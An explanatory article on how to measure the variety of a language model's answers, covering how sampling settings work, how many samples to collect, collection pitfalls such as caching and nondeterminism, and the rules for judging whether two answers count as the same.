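# How alike a language model's answers are: measuring it from outside, and why the model's own account is unreliable

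## What it means for a model's answers to be alike

A language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing whatever text it receives. Given the instruction "Write a metaphor about time", it might reply that time is a river. Given the same instruction in a new conversation, it might use a different image, or the same river in a slightly different sentence. Researchers who study the variety of model output repeat this many times and see how many different ideas appear. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, made this the best-known test prompt by giving a version of it to 25 models, fifty times each. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, later tried it on 15 mostly newer models and found a river in 80.5% of the answers. Whether that percentage is too high depends on how the answers were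 produced, what they are compared with, and what people wanted them for.

### How a model produces one answer

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or spaces, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on chance in AI systems, describes how a model generates an answer. The model takes all the text so far, including any of the answer already written, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. A separate routine, the decoder, then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token.

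A decoder can pick the most probable token every time, in which case the same input should give the same output, apart from small numerical differences between runs. More often, it picks at random, weighting each token by its probability. This works like dividing a line from 0 to 1 into segments, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. The computer generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and takes the token whose segment contains it. If only two words can follow "Time is a", "river" with probability 0.8 and "thief" with probability 0.2, four draws in five will give "river" on average. Each choice also affects the rest of the answer, because the model computes every later token from text that includes the chosen word.

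Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens these probabilities before the draw. At temperature T, each token's new probability is proportional to its old probability raised to the power 1/T. At T = 2 the exponent is one half, so 0.8 and 0.2 become their square roots, 0.894 and 0.447, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.67 and 0.33. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, the squares are 0.64 and 0.04, and the same division gives 0.94 and 0.06. (*A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) defines temperature by dividing the logarithms of the probabilities by T, and Hydari and Iqbal divide the scores by T. All three recipes give the same numbers.)

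| Temperature | "river" | "thief" | Chance that two fresh conversations give the same word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

Temperature never changes how the model ranks tokens by probability, so "river" remains the most likely token at every setting. It also acts on tokens and only indirectly on ideas, so a higher temperature may replace "winding" with "flowing" but keep the river. An evaluator can't raise it indefinitely either because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, high temperatures tend to produce incoherent text.

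Top-p, the other common setting, removes unlikely tokens altogether. The decoder sorts the tokens from most to least probable, keeps the shortest list whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. In one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, four tokens have probabilities 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. With top-p at 0.9, the decoder keeps the first three, because the first two add up to only 0.839, and the fourth can no longer occur. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced the method as nucleus sampling. The paper reported that drawing from the full list gave text that was less probable than human writing and lower in quality, while always going for the most probable text gave something too predictable. Top-p affects measurements of variety because, if the only token that can open a rare idea is removed, the idea will never appear,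 however many times the sampling is repeated.

Both studies of the time metaphor used a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, except that Schaeffer and colleagues set only the temperature for Anthropic's models. Evaluators can no longer always choose these settings, so they can measure the variety of some models' answers only at the company's defaults. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for developers, a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or Claude Opus 5 returns an error if it sets temperature or top-p to anything but the default. A user in the thread *GPT-5 models*, on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a similar error message for a small GPT-5 model, which accepted only a temperature of 1.

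### The output distribution

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to all the answers it could produce to one prompt under fixed settings. This distribution is too large to write out because, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible sequences of only twenty tokens, by Hydari and Iqbal's count. An evaluator can instead estimate it from samples, each of which is one answer from a fresh conversation.

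Each running conversation with a model is an instance. Instances share the same weights, the numbers that training has fixed and that determine the scores, but they don't have access to each other's conversations unless somebody connects them. If fifty fresh conversations are run, the last instance has no information that the other forty-nine have already produced a river. The answers can repeat without any copying because all fifty are drawn from the same lopsided distribution.

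Variety is a property of the distribution of a model's answers, so a single answer can't show it. "Time is a river" could come from a model that writes it 95% of the time or from one that writes it 5% of the time. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models. One complained that a single output from model A could just as well have come from model B. Another, before she had programmatic access, got her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times in ChatGPT to see the rarer behaviour. The paper's own example is a request for a short biography of a made-up historical figure. Most of the people in the resulting biographies are called Elara. The name works well in any one biography, so a user who asks only once has no reason to suspect that it recurs.

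A single answer can contain several ideas, and 132 of the 750 responses in Schaeffer and colleagues' data offered several metaphors instead of one. But if a model offers the same five metaphors every time, its answers hardly differ from one another, and a user who asks twice gets nothing new.

### Four kinds of sameness

People who complain that language models all sound the same may mean any of four things, and a model can show one of them without the others.

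Within-model variety is how much one model's answers to the same prompt differ. Between-model similarity is how alike different models' answers to the same prompt are. Low variety and high similarity can occur separately. If one model always writes "river" and another always writes "thief", neither has any variety, but their answers are not alike. If two models each spread their answers evenly over the same twenty images, both are varied, but a reader could not tell their outputs apart. Someone who consults several models for fresh ideas therefore needs low between-model similarity, which can't be established from each model's variety alone. Jiang and colleagues report that two models of the Qwen family, asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, produced the same sentence word for word. A match between two models from one developer is weak evidence about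 models in general, and comparisons across companies are stronger evidence.

A model's answers can also stay alike when a request is reworded. Each wording has its own output distribution, so fifty samples for one wording don't show how the model would answer another. Schaeffer and colleagues tested about the smallest change one can make to a prompt. The original study printed its prompt as "a metaphor about time", but its prompt file had "a metaphor involving time", so they gave both wordings to thirteen models. Most of their measures came out close for the two. Jiang and colleagues found that answers to fuller paraphrases of a query could also share whole phrases. Real users seldom type identical words, so if a model gave similar answers to any one wording but different answers to different wordings, the public would see much more variety than repeated sampling of one wording suggests.

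Answers can be alike in style or in ideas. The vehicle of a metaphor is the thing its subject is compared to, such as the river in "time is a river". Fifty answers can use the same vehicle in different words, or different vehicles in the same sentence pattern. One researcher whom Reif and colleagues interviewed had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet and got many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. "Is that similar?" she asked. The answer seems to depend on the purpose. A publisher of children's books would mind repeated names less than repeated plots, while somebody generating artificial customer records might mind only the repeated names.

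### Base models, post-training and mode collapse

Developers build an assistant in two stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned from a very large collection of writing only to continue text. Given "Write a metaphor about time", a base model may well add a second exercise, as a school worksheet would, instead of writing the metaphor. The second stage, post-training, teaches the model to answer. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, describe three common steps. Developers first train the model on example instructions paired with answers, then on ranked answers so that it favours the higher-ranked ones. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for producing correct answers.

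Many people blame post-training for the sameness of a model's answers, and the term "mode collapse" often implies that cause. The essayist Gwern's web page *Generative AI mode collapse* defines it as a loss of variety or creativity after post-training. Jiang and colleagues apply it to sameness within one model and between several. Fortier and colleagues argue that the narrowness is already latent in base models, a position that is hard to state if the definition assumes post-training is the cause. A safer definition of mode collapse is the concentration of a model's answers on a few possibilities, relative to a stated comparison, such as the base model, another assistant, or a group of people who received the same prompt.

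Mode collapse can make the effect of temperature hard to notice, but Gwern's page also claims that it makes temperature useless, which is too strong. If "river" has a probability of 0.999 and "thief" 0.001, doubling the temperature changes these to about 0.97 and 0.03. "Thief" becomes about thirty times more likely, but a user who asks ten times will still probably get "river" every time.

### When sameness is wanted

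Variety in a model's answers is not good in itself. A model should name the same capital of France in every conversation, for example. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) sorts the uses of language models into four contexts according to whether users and developers should welcome variation or treat it as a fault.

Sameness is desirable in two of the contexts. In the epistemic context, the aim is factual correctness and sound reasoning, and a model that strays from the right answer produces hallucination, plausible text that is false (the "madness" of the title). Only variation in meaning counts against the model, so two programs can differ in every line if they return the same correct result. In the safety context, Dhingra's "heaven", the aim is that a model keeps to its rules however a user phrases the request. Refusing to explain how to build a weapon does little good if the model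 explains it when the request is translated or framed as a role-play. This context also covers advice in medicine, law and finance, and ordinary business chatbots, which fail if they give conflicting answers to the same customer question. Consistency in this sense doesn't require identical text, and the people Reif and colleagues interviewed did not take it to mean that.

Variety is desirable in the other two contexts. The interactional context covers brainstorming, fiction and open questions, where variety is "magic" because users want something new or at least a range to choose from. Recommendations are a partial exception, since a person's tastes should narrow them. In the societal context, the aim is fair representation, and sameness is a "sin". A model that fills every unspecified role with a member of the majority leaves out everyone else, and one that gives a minority character the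 same few traits each time stereotypes them.

Some uses fit the scheme less neatly. Researchers sometimes have a model play hundreds of survey respondents, and Gwern's page warns that mode collapse undermines such work. If all the simulated respondents hold one opinion, the survey is worthless. Adding variety isn't enough to fix this, because a simulated electorate that disagrees more than the real one is also wrong. One of Reif and colleagues' interviewees wanted a distribution that "matches the output of actual people". Dhingra's single axis from sameness to difference can only describe answers as more or less varied, and a survey needs them to match a particular distribution.

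Suppose instead that somebody asks several instances to review a legal contract. Whether the contract contains a mistake is a factual matter, so by the epistemic standard the reviewers should converge. Yet a second reviewer is worth having only if it can catch what the first one missed. If five instances overlook the same faulty clause, their five approvals carry about as much information as one. One interviewee, who was building a tool with simulated experts from different scientific fields, had the same worry: if they all give the same advice, "then why not just make one?" Shared errors defeat the purpose of such a panel, and from the outside they can look identical to welcome agreement on the truth.

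A prompt can also fall under several contexts at once. Dhingra's example is "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" The model should give the same facts about drug interactions in every conversation and always refuse to suggest a dangerous dose, but it should offer a broad range of treatments. Dhingra gives no rule for settling such conflicts and doesn't claim that the four contexts are exhaustive. The example shows a problem with using any single score for how varied a model's answers are, because fifty answers that propose different therapies could get the same score as fifty that give different maximum doses.

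## Collecting repeated answers from a model

Most of the decisions that settle what repeated sampling can show come before the first request.

### The claim and the prompts

A testable claim about how repetitive a model is specifies the model, the kind of prompt, the settings and a number. For example, "over half of model A's metaphors about time will share one idea at its default settings" can be tested, but "this model always says the same thing" is too vague. What to collect depends on the claim. Testing a claim about metaphors in general requires many topics, while testing one about what the public sees requires prompts that real people have typed. Evaluators should write the claim down before sampling starts, because trying twelve topics and reporting the most repetitive one will exaggerate the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues fixed their twelve topics beforehand.

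Each prompt must allow many good answers. Jiang and colleagues started with 37,426 queries that people had put to GPT-4, taken from WildChat, a public collection of chats. They had another model classify each query, which left 26,070 open-ended ones, and people then checked the 100 used in the main experiments. Even prompts picked by hand can be unsuitable. According to *String Seed of Thought* (2025), every question in the test set NoveltyBench was chosen because it allows a wide range of distinct, good answers, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, threw out eight of its 100 hand-picked prompts. Four of the eight asked for several answers at once, and the other four didn't have several correct answers, so a model that always answered them correctly would lose marks for repeating itself.

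A prompt should also make clear how many answers the model should give. "Write a metaphor about time" apparently wasn't clear enough. One model in Schaeffer and colleagues' pool replied with a list of several metaphors 86% of the time, while none of the five OpenAI models ever did. Of the 37 images in the data, 26 appeared only in these lists. Adding "give exactly one" would have made the models easier to compare, but it would also have changed the prompt slightly.

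### Fixing the model and the settings

A product name such as "ChatGPT" can cover several models, and the company may replace them without notice. Evaluators therefore use the programming interface (API), where they specify an exact version in each request. Companies may still retire that version. When Schaeffer and colleagues later tried a second wording, two of their fifteen models had been retired, so they could compare the wordings on only thirteen.

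The system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's message, should be the same in every request, or absent. Consumer apps add their own system prompts, and some carry over information from a user's earlier chats, which can then affect the answers even in a new conversation.

If a request leaves out the temperature, the company's default applies, and defaults can differ between companies. Even the same temperature setting may not be comparable across models. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) notes that temperature usually runs from 0 to 2 but stops at 1 for Claude models, so "maximum temperature" means different things for different models. Some models don't let the user set the temperature at all, so *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) repeated its main experiment at temperature zero only with the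 models that allowed it. When some models have a fixed temperature, the evaluator can run every model at its default, which compares the products fairly but the underlying models less well.

The record of each answer should include the full prompt and system prompt, the model version, all settings (including those left at default), the time, and the raw reply with any error message. It should also show why the model stopped, since a length limit can cut an answer off before its idea appears.

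### Ten conversations or one list of ten

Asking for ten ideas in one conversation takes fewer requests than asking for one idea in each of ten conversations, but the two methods measure different things. In a list, the model generates the second idea from text that already contains the first, so it can avoid repeating it. Ten new conversations with the same prompt give ten independent draws from one output distribution.

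In *Ladders in Chaos* (2026), a study of machine translation, two translations drawn separately were identical about 90% of the time, but when the model had the first translation in its context, the second was almost never a copy. This advantage disappeared in longer sequences, where the model began to repeat its earlier outputs more often than separate draws repeated one another. A sentence has few good translations, so the 90% figure doesn't show how often answers to open questions would repeat. Liu and colleagues also found that asking for all the answers in one prompt gave the most diverse set.

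Random numbers make a cleaner test because the right distribution is known. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked eleven models for 1,000 numbers from each of fifteen probability distributions, once as a single list and once as 1,000 separate requests, then tested statistically whether the numbers fitted. The median pass rate was 7% for lists, and with separate requests ten of the eleven models failed on every distribution. When a model writes a list, it can follow a run of high numbers with some low ones. With separate requests it can't see its earlier numbers, so whatever number it favours keeps coming up.

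Lists have their own faults. Models tested in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) had trouble producing as many values as the prompt requested. When the values were meant to follow a bell curve, every list also started with a number from the same very small range, so lists that look varied inside can evidently still begin alike.

The right design depends on the claim. One person brainstorming gets a list, whereas thirty students who each ask for an essay topic get thirty independent answers. To test whether the next user would get a different list, the evaluator must collect many lists and treat each as a single sample.

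### How many answers are enough

The thirteen researchers Reif and colleagues interviewed often looked at five to ten outputs to "get a feel" for a model's behaviour, though the number they needed ranged from a handful to hundreds. They mostly read the outputs in notebooks or plain text files. One said that more examples would be useful but that "it's expensive to generate, and hard to qualitatively understand". Ten of the thirteen were PhD students, recruited through personal contacts, so the study can't show what ordinary users do. People who study language models probably sample more outputs than most users.

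Formal tests often collect similar numbers of answers. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) describes NoveltyBench as taking ten outputs per prompt, and *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) took ten per marketing brief. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing outputs closely, repeats a prompt three to twenty times.

Ten samples will often miss rare answers. If an idea appears in a share *p* of a model's answers, the probability that none of *n* independent samples contains it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an idea that appears in 5% of answers, this probability is about 60% with ten samples (0.95^10) and 8% with fifty (0.95^50).

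| True share of the idea | Missed by 5 samples | by 10 | by 50 | by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.11 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

An evaluator needs 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an idea at least once if the idea appears in 5% of the model's answers, and 299 if it appears in 1%.

Small samples mislead about common answers too. A model that writes "river" 75% of the time will write it ten times in a row in about one of every eighteen samples of ten, and anyone who stops there will think it writes nothing else. Answers can also repeat by chance. If a model is equally likely to give any of twenty ideas, ten answers will contain at least one repeat 93% of the time. The most common idea then makes up at least 20% of the sample, although its true share is 5%.

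More samples may keep producing new ideas for a long time. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, had models propose new products for college students. As the number of ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, they kept covering more of the range of possibilities, with no sign of levelling off. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) gave each model the same open-ended request 1,000 times, collecting one answer per request, and used the answers to estimate how many ideas had not yet appeared.

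To help people read the collected answers, Reif and colleagues built GROVE, a tool that merges the words that answers share into one branching diagram. They showed 47 people pairs of answer sets generated at temperatures 0.1 apart and asked which set was more diverse. Accuracy was 12 percentage points higher with the diagram than with a plain list. For detailed questions about sets of twenty answers, accuracy was higher with the list, by about 6 points for questions about one prompt and 10 for questions comparing two. The diversity result needs some caution because the study always counted the higher-temperature set as more diverse. With a gap of only 0.1, the lower-temperature set could easily be more varied by chance, and a participant who noticed would have been marked wrong.

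### Many prompts or many samples per prompt

If the total number of samples is fixed, taking more per prompt means using fewer prompts. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) measured the sources of variation in scores, using twelve models, ten prompts and 100 samples of each combination. The choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the answers were, the choice of model for 41%, and chance variation between samples for 11%. For the quantity of output, the figures were 4%, 51% and 34%. An originality score from one prompt is therefore a poor guide to other prompts, however many samples it is based on. These figures describe the scores of individual answers, and the variety among answers might behave differently, but I expect that claims about open-ended prompts in general would still need many prompts.

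Varying the wording raises a similar problem. *AlienBench* (2026), which asks models to describe creatures from other planets, collected ten answers to each of five paraphrases of its prompt, and acknowledges that sampling noise may explain some of the disagreement between wordings. Using fifty wordings with one answer each would be worse, because nobody could tell whether two answers differed because of the wording or by chance. Collecting many answers to each of a few wordings makes it possible to separate the two effects.

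### How collection goes wrong

**Stored and seeded replies.** Software between the evaluator and the model may save a reply and return it whenever the same request comes in. Fifty requests then yield one sample and forty-nine copies. Identical answers don't prove that this has happened. Schaeffer and colleagues found 18 groups of exact duplicates among 750 answers, but all were 55 words or shorter, and a model can easily write the same short sentence about a river twice. Long duplicates at a temperature of 1 are much more suspicious. A fixed seed, the number that starts the pseudo-random generator, can also cause repeated replies if the system makes sampling repeatable, so each request needs its own seed.

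A model's answers can differ even at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and more differences appeared later.

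The cause is that a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, that difference can swap their ranking. When the lab used routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. People who run a model on their own machines can do this too, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%.

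The 80 texts are a poor sign of variety, since their differences came from rounding and they all began with the same 102 tokens. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 likewise wrote 6 to 11 versions of a program per experiment at temperature zero. The versions differed in things like variable names and comments, and all were correct. Temperature zero also hides real variety. A model that gives "river" a probability of 0.55 and "thief" 0.45 will choose "river" every time.

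**Refusals.** If an evaluator counts refusals as one shared idea, a model that often refuses will look repetitive. Dropping refusals shrinks the sample, and retrying until the model complies hides how often it refused. It is safest to report refusals separately and give the result both with and without them. Answers that fit no category pose the same problem. In one of Schaeffer and colleagues' analyses, a fifth of the answers were unclassifiable, and the most common idea made up 48% of answers when these were excluded and 39% when they were included.

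**Different reasoning with the same answer.** Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that small rounding differences early on can lead to different chains of thought. These may still end in the same answer, so an evaluator who compares whole transcripts will overestimate the variety of answers users get. Differences in wording can mislead in the same way. When Reif and colleagues asked a model to name a Greek god or goddess at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, it kept answering Zeus in different sentences.

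### What 5,000 answers can detect

Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers to each of 100 prompts from every model, or 5,000 per model. Suppose an evaluator wants to compare two models using the same number of answers from each. For each prompt, the evaluator has used a small trial run to choose one idea to count, which each model expresses in roughly half of its answers. The true difference in how often the two models express the idea varies from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

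With *m* prompts and *n* samples per prompt, the standard error of the average gap is √(0.2²/*m* + 0.5/(*mn*)). The first term comes from the choice of prompts and the second from randomness in the sampled answers. A true gap of about 2.8 standard errors gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level.

| Prompts × samples | Average gap the design can detect | Chance of missing a 5% idea on one prompt |
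|---|---|---|
| 10 × 500 | 18 points | under 0.001 |
| 100 × 50 | 6 points | 0.08 |
| 500 × 10 | 4 points | 0.60 |

All three designs use 5,000 answers per model. Using 500 prompts gives the most precise average but misses most of the rare ideas, while using ten finds the rare ideas but is a poor guide to prompts in general. The middle design, with 100 prompts and fifty answers to each, is a reasonable compromise, although it is weak on any single prompt. With fifty answers from each model, the evaluator could expect to detect a difference between two models on the time metaphor only if it were at least about 28 percentage points. The budget should also cover comparing the answers, since fifty answers make 1,225 pairs per prompt, or 122,500 pairs across a hundred prompts.

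## Deciding when two answers are the same

Before measuring how varied fifty answers are, an evaluator needs a rule for which of them count as the same. Different rules can give quite different results for the same texts. Take four made-up answers to "Write a metaphor about time":

- River: "Time is a river that carries everything away."
- Thief: "Time is a thief that carries everything away."
- Downstream: "The years sweep all things downstream."
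- Stone: "Time is a river that polishes every stone."

The river and thief answers differ in one word but compare time to different things. The river and downstream answers share no words, yet most readers would take them to mean the same thing. The stone answer also uses the river but makes a different point, that time shapes things instead of removing them.

| Rule | Groups | Number of groups |
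|---|---|---|
| Identical text | each answer alone | 4 |
| At least half the words in common | river + thief; downstream; stone | 3 |
| Each answer implies the other | river + downstream; thief; stone | 3 |
| Same image | river + downstream + stone; thief | 2 |
| Same point about time | river + thief + downstream; stone | 2 |

The last three rows give the counts a careful human reader would get, and software that applies the same rules may group the answers differently. Two rules can also give the same count but match different answers, as in the second and third rows.

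### Exact match and shared words

Exact match compares two texts character by character, usually after converting them to lowercase and removing punctuation. It takes very little compute and works well when the answer is a single name or number. For example, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly gives "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city, and exact match can count those repeats. But it can miss repeats even among names. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, asked GPT-4o to name a dappled-grey filly and got both "Silver Mist" and "Silvermist", which exact match counts as different answers.

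Overlap measures count shared words or n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams in a set of answers by the total number, and Self-BLEU averages the n-gram overlap between answers. A simpler measure for two answers divides the number of words they share by the number of different words across both. This gives 7/9, or 0.78, for the river and thief answers, 0.45 for river and stone, and zero for river and downstream.

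These measures take little compute, are easy to check, and suit claims about stock phrases. They are poor measures of ideas because they match answers that share words but differ in meaning, and they miss paraphrases. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, give an example with sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. On Self-BLEU, reversed so that higher means more diverse, four near-identical paraphrases scored 0.593, while a more varied set, in which one couple left the dog at home, scored only 0.486. Measures of this kind also gave high diversity scores to sentences whose words the researchers had shuffled into nonsense.

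A rule for deciding whether two answers match doesn't determine how to group three or more. With a cutoff of 0.4, the river answer matches both the thief answer and the stone answer, but those two don't match each other because they share only 4 of 12 words, or 0.33. Linking answers through a common neighbour puts all three in one group, while requiring every pair to match splits them. Evaluators should report which method they used.

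### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and learns during training to give related texts similar vectors. To compare two texts, the evaluator computes the cosine of the angle between their vectors **a** and **b**:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Comparing fifty answers takes only fifty runs of the embedding model, plus simple arithmetic for the 1,225 pairs, so this rule needs the least computation of any that take account of meaning.

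Two answers can have a high cosine because they share a topic, format or style as well as because they share an idea. All four time metaphors would probably score fairly high with one another. The comparison that matters is whether the river answer would score higher with its paraphrase than with the thief answer, and that's hard to say in advance. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt typically score about 0.7 even when their ideas differ. They also used the AUC to test how well cosine predicts whether two answers share an idea. The AUC is the probability that a random same-idea pair scores higher than a random different-idea pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median over fifteen prompts was 0.727. A language model labelled the ideas, so the figure measures agreement with that model and only indirectly with people.

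A few entries of the vectors can also dominate the cosine. Suppose the first entry is about 10 for every text, and two texts have the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99, although only their first entries match. If the evaluator subtracts each entry's average over many texts, the first entry drops to about zero, and if the other two entries average about zero, so does the cosine. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Timkey and van Schijndel, who found such "rogue dimensions" in language models' internal representations. Standardising the dimensions brought the similarities closer to human judgments.

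That result doesn't show how badly the problem affects embedding models built for comparing texts. In the embedding model Jiang and colleagues used, answers to unrelated prompts have a median cosine of only about 0.11, so a large entry common to all texts can't be inflating every score. A few dimensions that respond to topic or format could still dominate the scores between answers to one prompt. Repeating the analysis with standardised vectors and a second embedding model takes little work and would reveal some of these problems.

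### Mutual entailment

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Under the mutual entailment rule, two answers are the same if each entails the other. For example, "Paris" and "It's the city of Paris" count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France. A model trained on sentence pairs that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither can judge this, usually with the question attached to each answer.

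Semantic entropy, a measure from Kuhn and colleagues, uses this notion of sameness. Reif and colleagues list it among the quantitative measures of how much a model's outputs vary. The method groups answers that entail each other, adds up the probability of each group, and measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups. A model therefore counts as uncertain if it gives ten different facts, but not if it phrases one fact in ten ways.

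Checking every pair among fifty answers in both directions takes 2,450 runs of the entailment model. Comparing each new answer with one member of each existing group takes far fewer.

The rule works best for short factual answers. Any added detail can break a match. For example, "Time is a river that carries everything away" entails "Time is a river", but the second doesn't entail the first. Two essays that make the same case with different examples would almost never entail each other, so they would count as different. Metaphors are also hard to compare this way, because time isn't literally a river or a thief, and it is unclear what else someone who calls it either one has to accept.

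### A classifier trained on human judgments

An evaluator can also have people label pairs of answers and train a model to predict the labels. For their labels, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues defined two answers as functionally equivalent unless a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent by this rule. The stories about Joe and his dog Fido would presumably count as different, because their plots differed.

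The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers from a range of models. They used 1,000 pairs to train DeBERTa, a comparatively small language model suited to classification, and held out 100 to test it. It reached an AUC of 0.81, well above word-overlap measures and two OpenAI models trained on the same pairs. People supplied only the labels, although Schaeffer and colleagues describe the training texts as human-written. The AUC isn't directly comparable with the 0.727 for cosine, because the prompts and labels differ.

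The paper reports the classifier's accuracy as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix, with an F1 score of 0.811 in both. F1 combines the share of predicted matches that are right with the share of true matches found. On 100 pairs, and with the usual formula, an F1 of 0.811 is possible with 79 correct answers but not with 71, so the lower figure is probably a mistake. Sampling error alone makes the accuracy uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. The paper credits one author with the labelling, so the "human judgments" may be largely one person's.

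Labelling takes most of the effort, because the finished classifier needs little compute to run. The classifier may not transfer to other kinds of answer, though. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) required a second classifier to compare solutions to maths problems, and reports that it was 89% accurate on 200 held-out examples.

Errors on pairs also add up when the classifier is used to form groups. NoveltyBench compares each new answer with one randomly chosen member of each existing group and puts it in the first group that matches. Suppose the classifier misjudges each pair 10% of the time, and its errors are independent. If ten answers are all different, the procedure will find about 7 groups on average instead of 10. If all ten are the same, it will find about 1.6 on average instead of 1. Very repetitive and very varied models will therefore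 look more alike than they are.

### A language model that labels ideas

Large language models can judge whether two answers are the same without special training. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* gives an example prompt for comparing two answers. The model reads them with the original request, reasons briefly, and then decides whether the second would give a reader substantially new or different information. Alternatively, the model can label each answer with its main idea, and answers with the same label form a group. This takes one label per answer instead of one judgment per pair, and a person can check any label by reading the answer.

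How answers are grouped depends on what the labeller is asked. If asked what each metaphor compares time to, it should group the stone answer with the river. If asked what each metaphor claims about time, it should group the thief, rather than the stone answer, with the river. Schaeffer and colleagues recorded both when they relabelled the time metaphors, and let Claude Fable 5 add new labels as it worked through the answers in batches. They then merged labels that named the same thing, such as "fuse" with "candle" and "conveyor-belt" with "train", but kept "ocean" apart from "tide" and "glacier" apart from "river". As they acknowledge, a coarser labelling could have merged ocean and tide into river, and there is no external standard for deciding which labelling is right. Since every batch built on the earlier labels, an early mistake could spread to later ones.

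To check the labels, a second reader that had not seen the list labelled 100 of the answers. Its main image matched one of the recorded images by name in 89 cases, and in all 100 when synonyms counted. But the second reader was another instance of a language model, and the researchers labelled only 15 of the 750 answers themselves. Two instances of one model can make the same mistake, so their agreement is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy.

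Language models are also biased judges. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala asked GPT-4o which of two sets of sentences was more diverse, and it picked the second set 87% of the time, even though they had randomized the order. So they had it score each set from 1 to 5 instead, and averaged five runs.

Another worry is that model judges prefer text like their own, as Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found. Schaeffer and colleagues cite this result and conclude that using language models to rate the similarity of language models' outputs is circular. But a judge that prefers text like its own won't necessarily misjudge whether two answers match. Naming an image also leaves less room for taste than scoring similarity, and Claude Fable 5, which did the labelling, wasn't one of the fifteen models whose answers it labelled, though six of them came from the same company. It would still be sensible to repeat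 the labelling with a model from another company.

### How the measures compare with people

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) describes a test that separates wording from content. Crowdworkers wrote five responses to a text, making the content as different as possible, then chose one of their responses and rephrased it five times. Both sets vary in wording but only the first varies in content, so a good measure of content diversity should distinguish the two. The researchers collected 200 sets for each of three tasks, and ten other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of sets that each measure classified correctly.

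| Measure | Story endings | Replies to online comments | Continuations of three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Cosine of Sentence-BERT embeddings | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human ratings | 95% | 81% | 89% |

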